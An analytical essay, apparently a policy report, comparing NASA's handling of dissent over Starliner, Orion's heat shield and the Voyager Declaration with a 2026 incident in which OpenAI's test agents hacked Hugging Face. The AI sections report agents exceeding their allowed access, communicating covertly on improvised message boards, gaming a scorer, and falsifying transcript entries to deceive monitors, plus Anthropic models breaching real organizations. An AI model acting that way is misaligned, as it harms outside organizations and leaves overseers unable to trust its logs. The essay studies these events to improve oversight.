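The team drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from line engineers to senior managers. Some thought NASA had been expected to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. They described strong personalities in the program and at Boeing who presented data so optimistically that it sounded like lobbying. One interviewee compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". The mission management team published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case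 the decision on how the crew would return was made there.

Others had given a much more favorable account at the time. On 1 August 2024 the former astronaut Kent Rominger, a member of the safety panel, said that the culture appeared healthy, people were speaking up and others were listening. In September, Stich denied that there had been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting", but an interviewee told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings."

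Stich may have been thinking only of the final discussions, and Rominger saw the debate from outside. Interviews months after a quarrel also tend to bring out grievances. But several people raised the unprofessional behavior without being asked, which makes it difficult to dismiss. Isaacman had a reason to be harsh about his predecessors, but the team had finished its work before he took office. Most likely, people did speak up, their objections did affect the decision, and some of them were treated badly for it in those meetings. The five tests do not measure that treatment. Starliner's doubters persisted, but an engineer who remembers that summer may keep quiet next time.

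The investigators blamed three root causes, none of them a faulty part:

- NASA had taken a "hands-off" approach to the contract, which left it without enough data about the vehicle.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the range they had qualified for.
- The program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted greater risk.

NASA also failed to classify the event promptly. Its most serious classification, a Type A mishap, covers the loss of a crew, damage of more than $2 million, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Starliner lost control of its movement on 6 June 2024, but NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap until February 2026, twenty months later. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that an early declaration of a mishap or a "high visibility close call"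 would have given the safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Former astronaut Charlie Precourt, speaking for the panel, said that without such a declaration, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had wanted the Technical Authority to have the power to classify anomalies, but NASA had never granted it. In 2024 engineers still studied Starliner's thrusters without a classification, but the lack of one left the program that wanted the spacecraft to succeed in charge of explaining what had happened to it.

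NASA has said it will not fly another crew on Starliner until it understands and corrects the faults. In June 2026, Rominger told a public meeting that NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigators' findings. The next flight, without a crew, could be up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

### The damaged shield on Artemis I

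Orion, the capsule for NASA's Moon missions, faces temperatures of about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit when it reenters the atmosphere. Its heat shield uses Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually, carrying heat off with it. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, pieces of char broke off in more than 100 places. This could have left the capsule with too little protection, and the debris could have damaged its parachutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reported unexpected melting in the bolts that join the capsule to its service module.

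NASA took about two years to settle on an explanation for the lost char. Artemis I had used a "skip" re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and then descends again. Avcoat, the heat shield material, gives off gas when hot. Where the material was not permeable, the gas could not escape, and pressure built up during the gentler part of the re-entry until the char cracked and came away. According to NASA, engineers ran 121 tests in eight campaigns to support this account.

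For Artemis II, NASA kept the same shield material but changed the re-entry path to make the skip less pronounced. The Orion program manager, Howard Hu, predicted some loss of char, but much less than on Artemis I, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. New Space Economy reports that, in case NASA was wrong, engineers exposed the structure beneath the shield to extreme heat for up to ten minutes and concluded that the crew would survive a partial failure.

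### Camarda's objections and NASA's reply

Charles Camarda was the best-known critic. He spent two decades as a NASA research scientist before becoming an astronaut, and he flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia disaster. In December 2024, soon after NASA announced its findings, Florida Media Now's *Former Astronaut Questions Artemis II Safety* (2024) reported his doubts about the agency's approach. In a January 2026 open letter, he argued that NASA had not fully characterized the risks. He told KEYT that the plan was "crazy" and complained to AccuWeather that the agency had kept "kicking the can down the road" when it could have solved the problem long before.

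His side had a strong point about testing. Laboratory samples can show how Avcoat cracks, but NASA had not flown the revised re-entry without a crew, so the first full trial would have four people aboard. NASA pointed to its ground tests and to an independent review team. According to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, the team's chair said its members were convinced that engineers had reproduced the cracking seen on Artemis I. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with expertise in heat shields, had also raised concerns about the agency's decision-making but came to defend its work on the shield.

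Isaacman brought the two sides together at headquarters on 8 January 2026, a few weeks after taking office. He invited Camarda, Olivas, NASA's engineers and two reporters. Camarda expected a technical debate. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he writes that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final and that he, Camarda, would not be allowed to present his position. An Ars Technica account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* is more favorable to Isaacman but gives the same order of events. In that account, Isaacman said at the outset that he had reviewed the data, talked to the engineers and accepted the plan to fly. He hoped that giving the critics access to the same experts would ease their concerns.

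The meeting was a generous explanation, but it could not serve as an appeal because NASA had already decided. An administrator cannot reopen a two-year investigation for every outside critic, and letting reporters watch engineers answer hard questions was more openness than NASA showed over Columbia. Still, the same conversation would have been more useful in 2024, before the agency committed itself.

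### What the flight showed

Artemis II carried Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and the Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen around the Moon and splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April 2026. NASA reported that the heat shield lost much less char than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that the loss matched the ground tests. Wiseman saw slight damage on the shield's shoulder, where it meets the cone of the capsule, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. These findings came from early inspections by eye and camera. Engineers planned to X-ray the shield at Marshall Space Flight Center, WFTV reported, and NASA had already decided to modify the design for later flights.

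As with Discovery's flight in 2006, the safe landing alone is very weak evidence that Camarda was wrong. Before the return, another critic told Scientific American that the mission would probably end well, but put the chance of a heat-shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50.

Suppose a reader considers the critic's risk figure of 1 in 5 and a reassuring figure of 1 in 500, invented for this example, equally likely to be right. The chance of a safe return was 80% under the first and 99.8% under the second. Learning that the crew is safe should reduce the reader's belief in the critic's figure from 50% to about 44%. If the critic's figure were 1 in 50, the reader's belief in it should fall only to 49.5%.

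The condition of the heat shield is much better evidence. NASA had predicted that the new path would still cause some char loss, but far less of it, and its inspectors found this. The result supports NASA's theory about trapped gas and weakens the charge that it did not understand the damage. It matters less to whether NASA should have made the test with people aboard, which depends on how confident NASA was entitled to be beforehand.

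The Starliner decision should be judged the same way. The capsule landed safely without a crew, yet hardly anyone thinks this proves that the engineers who kept the crew off it were wrong. Anyone who thinks Artemis II's splashdown proved Camarda wrong would have to conclude that those engineers were wrong too.

### The Voyager Declaration

The protest of July 2025 concerned NASA's channels for dissent. The White House had proposed deep cuts to NASA's science budget, and the agency was losing staff. On 21 July, employees sent the "Voyager Declaration" to members of Congress and to Sean Duffy, who had become interim administrator less than two weeks earlier. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science organized the declaration. Of its 287 signatories, 131 gave their names, including at least 55 current employees, and 156 stayed anonymous, according to WTTW's *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke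 ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025).

Jezebel's *‘Catastrophic Impacts’* reports that the signatories listed seven items of "Formal Dissent". They objected to the closing of missions that Congress had funded, staff reductions, indiscriminate research cuts and proposed changes to the Technical Authority. They warned of a "dangerous turn away from the lessons learned following the Columbia disaster". They explain in Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* that they wrote directly to Duffy because he was the last step in the chain of Technical Authority and because their complaints concerned the whole agency instead of one project.

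NASA's press secretary answered that the reductions were "designed to protect safety-critical roles" and that the agency would never compromise on safety, according to NNPA's *"Voyager Declaration" Warns NASA Missions at Risk from Budget Ax*. The answer offered reassurance but no reasons that an engineer could check. A formal dissent should end with a documented decision sent to the dissenter, but managers probably could not have sent one to the 156 people whose names they did not have.

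The signatories had good reason to stay anonymous. Scientific American (2025) noted that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had put more than 100 signatories of a similar letter on administrative leave. The director of the National Institutes of Health, however, had promised to foster respectful dissent. NASA's rules forbid retaliation, but people judge such a promise partly by how other agencies are treating their staff.

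It is unclear whether NASA has formally reduced the Technical Authority's powers since then. The safety panel was still worried in February 2026, and its 2025 annual report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with workforce, acquisition and budgets, according to NASA. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* adds that cuts would leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960, and that commercial service contracts blurred responsibility for safety. Even with its formal powers intact, the Technical Authority could lose the engineers who know when to use them. Starliner also showed that it cannot properly judge a vehicle when the contract gives NASA too little data about it.

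### Inside and outside the procedure

| Test | Starliner's return, 2024 | Camarda on Artemis II | Voyager Declaration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote it down | Yes, at least in the technical analyses, though no formal dissent is public | Yes | Yes |
| It reached the person who decides | Yes, through the reviews | Yes, but after the decision | Sent to Duffy, with no public sign of how he received it |
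| It got a reasoned answer | Yes: NASA accepted that the uncertainty was too great | Yes, from NASA's engineers, though he says he could not present his own case | No: a general assurance |
| It could change an action | Yes, and it did | No: Isaacman had already made up his mind | In principle: Duffy could have dropped the changes |
| Someone reopened it when new evidence came | Yes: the White Sands tests increased NASA's doubts | In part: NASA examined the shield after the flight | No direct sign, though the safety panel raised the subject again |

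The Starliner engineers succeeded by withholding the agreement NASA needed before it could put the crew in the capsule, so they did not have to win an appeal. NASA did not need Camarda's agreement. He could speak more freely than an employee, and he attracted enough attention to get a meeting with Isaacman, the administrator, but Isaacman did not have to rule on his objections. Camarda also had to rely on NASA for most of the data he was disputing.

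Most of the declaration's signatories were insiders, yet they had nearly as little power. The formal dissent procedure works best for a specific technical choice that a higher manager can judge, but the declaration made seven complaints about the agency's direction. It also went to the official whose administration was making the changes, so one party to the appeal was also its final judge. The annual reports to Congress that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had recommended would at least have let someone outside NASA notice if the technical authority was weakening. The signatories copied in Congress for much the same reason, but NASA's dissent rules do not require Congress to reply.

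## Who decides what an AI incident means in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands on a computer.) OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the same behavior in May and June but had not stopped it. Three outside researchers later read the agents' transcripts and disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents had been trying to do.

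### Signs before the break-in

OpenAI gave its own account in a technical report on 26 August. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that existed only to let them install software. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the service this way and also found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

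On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the hole the agents had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the agents were communicating, or understand what that meant. By the end of the next day the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

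NASA had made a similar mistake with the shuttle's foam in 1983, when it repaired the tiles and considered the problem resolved. OpenAI's repair was also necessary, but it did not address the cause, which was that agents given a task they could not do looked for a way around it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had wanted an independent authority to decide what counts as an anomaly, but at OpenAI in June that decision fell to whoever was on call. OpenAI's account of the day mentions no disagreement, so there may have been no minority warning. The people who could have recommended stopping the test had the evidence but did not think it serious enough to do so.

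OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Once testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with reduced safeguards. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used credentials that people had left exposed online to get deep into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, after another alarm, and announced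 this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The two main accounts of the incident are OpenAI's own report and a joint report by METR and Redwood, published on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the joint report at 91. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, posted a summary the next day under the joint report's title.

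METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. Ryan Greenblatt and METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' behavior.

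That question suited OpenAI because answering yes would put some of the blame on the test, but the evidence does support that answer. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were not solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The excluded questions are more important. METR could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behavior. It also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to trace such behavior to particular training runs and judge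 whether a developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI itself answered the question about training, and METR had no part in checking the answer.

The window also missed relevant events by six days. On 19 July, agents running on a second unreleased model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra, then its next model, but had different later training. The second model's behavior is good evidence about whether the first model's behavior was a one-off.

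### What the outsiders could see and publish

OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team checked this selection by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They could identify the agents behind three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and they warned OpenAI that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the team back.

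On the last visit, the team received about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search whose rules they knew. This time they could trace nearly all of 100 random messages. The new material changed their findings. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the team discovered only on the second-to-last day how hard the agents had worked to manipulate their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the public might not have learned of this from METR.

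An objection about the evidence reached people who could act on it, and they responded with more evidence, which is the most encouraging part of the arrangement. But METR depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. It could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and it could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the joint report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

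METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this influenced their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI read the joint report in draft and drew on the investigation for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not respond to OpenAI's findings.

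### What the agents were after

The evidence about motive comes mostly from each agent's chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. It calls this "reward hacking", earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July, based partly on Hugging Face's account. Cotra began with the same assumption.

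She and her colleagues changed their minds after reading the transcripts. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

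The best argument for this reading is that an agent that already has the answers has little reason to steal them. The figures are weaker evidence. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. It also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. METR is probably right about the main motive, but someone with the transcripts could reasonably argue that it has made the agents sound more purposeful than they were.

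The difference affects the remedy. If agents steal answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but if they study the scorer to deceive it, the records investigators will rely on after the next incident are at risk.

The two reports seem to conflict on those records. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it read contained falsified entries, which showed a different command from the one that ran. The examples it found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries. Both reports could be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave METR, but METR thought its transcripts were the kind a scoring model would have used. A joint statement like the one in NASA's dissent procedure would probably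 have exposed this conflict before publication.

The reports also differ over how far to generalize from the incident. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario", produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but its own evidence makes this hard to accept. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the more serious kind of unauthorized communication rose sharply. It also found cases where training had rewarded such behavior. The exact combination in July may have been rare, but some of the behavior involved was becoming more common. METR adds that people had reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

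In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about research models that run without those protections, as in the incident.

Cotra considers the incident much graver than either report does. She writes that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She forecasts that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. She offers no scale for measuring the "50%", but her view deserves attention because she is one of the few people outside OpenAI who have read the transcripts.

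### Where a contrary reading can go

Anyone disputing METR's judgment about motive has the same problem Charles Camarda had with Orion's heat shield, because the other side holds most of the data. OpenAI has the transcripts, and the published excerpts are too few to show what a typical agent was thinking.

In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticized the narrow date range and the forbidden questions. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and withhold future access. A third replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate. These are fair points about the investigation's terms, but none of the commenters could test the findings.

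Several readers also worried about how METR had done the analysis. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the AI's summary did not make the deception clear. A second AI review, done at METR's request, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents had approved. The investigators caught this example, but they say they could have missed others and cannot rule out that the model misled them. Israel's Revision Department had a milder version of the problem if, as Idan Roll claims, it relied on the analysts' own summaries.

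At present, a contrary reading of the incident may be recorded in a footnote, a personal essay or a comment thread. Being written down is enough to pass the first of the five tests. But OpenAI has no known duty to respond to such a reading, and nobody has to reopen the question of motive if new transcripts appear.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

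Calling the test "misconfigured" explains how it could reach real organizations, but not why the models went ahead. A model that takes every computer within reach to be part of the exercise has made a factual mistake, which better settings may be enough to fix. If a model identifies a target as real and continues, the problem lies in the model. Using the word "misconfigured" could easily have sent a possible warning to the people who maintain the equipment, as using "turnaround issue" did at NASA.

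In this case the explanation doesn't seem to have closed the inquiry. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, which goes further than correcting a setting. In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. Judging whether the explanation was adequate would take the kind of access to transcripts that METR had at OpenAI.

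### What the existing channels can see, say and stop

OpenAI is expanding the automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alarms now page staff at any time of day. Its most useful reform is to expect staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This means somebody has to show that it is safe to continue, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

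Automated alarms matter here because the agents did not raise the alarm themselves. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. The new rule's weakness is that OpenAI's own staff still decide what counts as a false alarm. OpenAI says it is still clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

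Two internal bodies rank above the responders. The Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. That power would not have helped in July because OpenAI never intended to release the research model, just as the power to veto a launch would not have helped once Columbia was in orbit.

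Outsiders can sometimes publish a disagreement. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and published its own assessment. Such a review covers the argument the company chose to write down, so the reviewer may never see an incident the company considers minor.

Embedded evaluators could get around this by working inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. As of 7 October 2026, it was too early to judge the pledges by results. They will help with disputes like this one only if the evaluators can read raw transcripts and publish interpretations that the company dislikes.

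The White House accord of 29 September is broader but also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A legal duty to be audited, like the one in Illinois, is harder for a company to abandon. But an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its incident procedure would have found little to criticize in June, when the responders investigated and made a poor judgment.

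California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. This requirement comes closer to guaranteeing an answer than anything in the Israeli unit's original charter. The European Union has extended its own whistleblower protections to violations of its AI Act.

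| Channel | What it can see | What it can say | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's on-call staff | Alarms about agents' reasoning and actions | Warnings to colleagues and leaders | The activity that set off the alarm |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assessments of models and safeguards | Recommendations to OpenAI's leaders | Nothing by itself |
| METR and Redwood, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Answers to seven questions, after OpenAI's redactions | Nothing |
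| Employees covered by California's law | Whatever their work shows them | Reports of catastrophic danger or violations | Nothing directly |

Companies also have their own policies. In 2024, OpenAI published one for raising concerns, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included an anonymous way for staff to report possible breaches of it. But these policies, like the laws, work best for someone who can point to misconduct or an obvious danger. An engineer who had looked at the message board on 27 June and thought it meant more than the on-call staff believed would have had only a different interpretation to offer, with no violation to report and little proof of catastrophe.

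## What a dissent body for AI incidents would need

AI companies have staff who respond to alarms and committees that judge whether a model is safe to release, but no office is known to have the job of taking up unpopular interpretations of incidents. The Israeli and American cases suggest what such an office would need, because most of the warnings in them failed for lack of a particular power or duty.

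1. The office can classify an incident as a possible precursor, an early sign of something worse. Shuttle managers declined to class the foam loss of October 2002 as an anomaly, and Columbia flew before anyone had explained it.
2. Its staff can read the raw logs and question whoever first noticed the problem. Linda Ham asked several managers who needed pictures of Columbia's wing, but never the engineers who wanted them.
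3. Anyone who sincerely disagrees with the official reading can bring the case to the office, and the office also looks for such people. In September 2023 the head of the Revision Department had an argument about why Hamas would attack and Sergeant V. had evidence of how, but apparently nobody put the two together.
4. A named person with the authority to act answers each dissent in writing by a fixed date. Israeli naval intelligence drafted a reply to Shlomo Kashi's letter about Hezbollah's missiles and never sent it.
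5. A register lists the signs that each rejected dissent predicted, and somebody has to reopen the case when one appears. Kashi checked his own file every month, but the naval officers who discussed the threat to their ships in July 2006 did not take up his letter.
6. Release dates affect neither the office's budget nor its members' careers. Before Columbia, the shuttle program paid for most of the safety work that was supposed to check it.
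7. The office can go past the chief executive to the board or a regulator. The NASA employees who signed the Voyager Declaration sent their formal dissent to the official whose changes they were protesting against.

Neither organization ever had all of these at once.

### Opening a file before anyone gets hurt

Incident laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one involving a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious incidents.

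California's law, whose definition New York has adopted, also covers a slightly earlier stage, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

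Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the agents' message board that its staff found on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company had suffered harm yet, and nobody had asked whether the agents were deceiving anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also points out that the European duties for the most capable general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never released that way. Even where the European rules apply, they require a company to investigate but do not specifically require AI system providers to report their findings, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

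Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other dangerous industries have them. The usual worry about creating one is false alarms. Sorting the alerts from companies' automated monitors is already a burden, and an office that could treat anything as a precursor to an incident would add to it. But relying on the monitors alone would be a mistake. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

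The best protection against false alarms is to require little when an incident is classified as a precursor: staff preserve the evidence, someone writes down what else the incident could mean, and a named manager responds by a set date. The classification would not mean that the danger is real. Dissent can be useful even when it is usually wrong, so nobody should count each unconfirmed precursor as a blunder. Preserving evidence matters because repairs can destroy it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that when the company rebuilt the service its agents had been abusing, it also wiped their message board.

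Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. NASA's flight-by-flight handling of foam strikes is a good argument for keeping one file with many entries. But grouping incidents by cause means assuming what caused them, which is the question in dispute. The office could let the dissenter and the responsible team each propose a grouping, and keep both.

### Raw logs, secrets and AI reviewers

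Investigators need more than a summary of an AI incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, information about the tools the agent used, and anything else they need to reconstruct the event. Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this, since logs can contain private data, trade secrets and working methods of attack.

One compromise is to let insiders see more than outsiders. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) prefer an internal audit team whose head brings in outside specialists and limits what each of them sees. They point to METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

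That is a reasonable way to check whether a company's argument holds together, but a poor way to find out whether an incident means something else, because a contrary reading often depends on a detail that the summary's writer thought unimportant. METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack changed when OpenAI gave it more transcripts. At least some members of the review office therefore need to see everything. The public can see less, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sensibly suggests that a company may keep a record's contents secret but never its existence.

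Lawsuits also give engineers a reason to stay silent. After the July attack, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, The Next Web reports. A lawyer might well advise engineers there to put fewer doubts in writing. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on a proposal to separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. Complete immunity would go too far, because people harmed by an AI system would lose their evidence. Protecting the written dissent and the reply, but leaving the logs available to courts, would keep most of the benefit.

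No human staff could read all the logs. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. METR relied on an AI reader that often adopted the agents' viewpoint. Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of deceptive transcripts, the two together will miss only 4% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same ones.

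The office can measure this by planting transcripts that contain known deceptions and having people read a random sample of the rest. Using a rival company's model as one of the reviewers would probably help too, though the two companies would have to agree on how to protect the transcripts. These methods miss any kind of deception that nobody has thought to plant and that doesn't appear in the sample.

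### Answers, deadlines and independence

AMAN's analysts ignored Amos Yadlin's rule on replies when they received the Egyptian paper, so there should be a consequence for missing a reply deadline. If a manager misses one, the case should go to the next level up, and the disputed activity should stay on hold in the meantime.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose time limits of this sort, under which an unresolved concern would pass from a senior manager to the board and then to an independent body outside the company. Usually, people know who raised an objection but aren't sure who overruled it. The proposal would have the record name whoever made the decision, while an outside supervisor kept the challenger's name confidential.

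A manager could still sign a polite refusal every week, which would turn the process into the ritual that Richard Betts feared. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most revealing figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could inflate that number by conceding trivial points, so someone would have to read a sample of the changes. But if the office handled fifty dissents in a year and none changed a decision, the board should suspect that the process had become a formality.

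Speed is harder to achieve. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid audit reviews that take six to eight weeks, roughly 40% to 50% of the average gap of about 110 days that they report between major model releases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had only two weeks between the June alarm and the attack, so such a review would have come too late. A dissent body has to give its first answer within days, even if it can only say that it doesn't know yet and list what has been switched off until it does.

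Longer investigations still matter, because a company that postpones them trains or releases a new model before it has adequately assessed the incidents and uncertainties from the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to state in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step. They admit that companies could manipulate both figures and define the review narrowly. The comparison is still worth publishing, because it would show a widening gap between build time and review time even if neither figure meant much by itself.

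An office that meets its deadlines can still come to see things as management does. An in-house team knows the systems best, but its members may end up judging safeguards they helped design. Outsiders have more credibility but know less about the systems, and a company that hires them can decline to hire them again. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying reviewers from a common fund that all participating companies contribute to. They suggest testing independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

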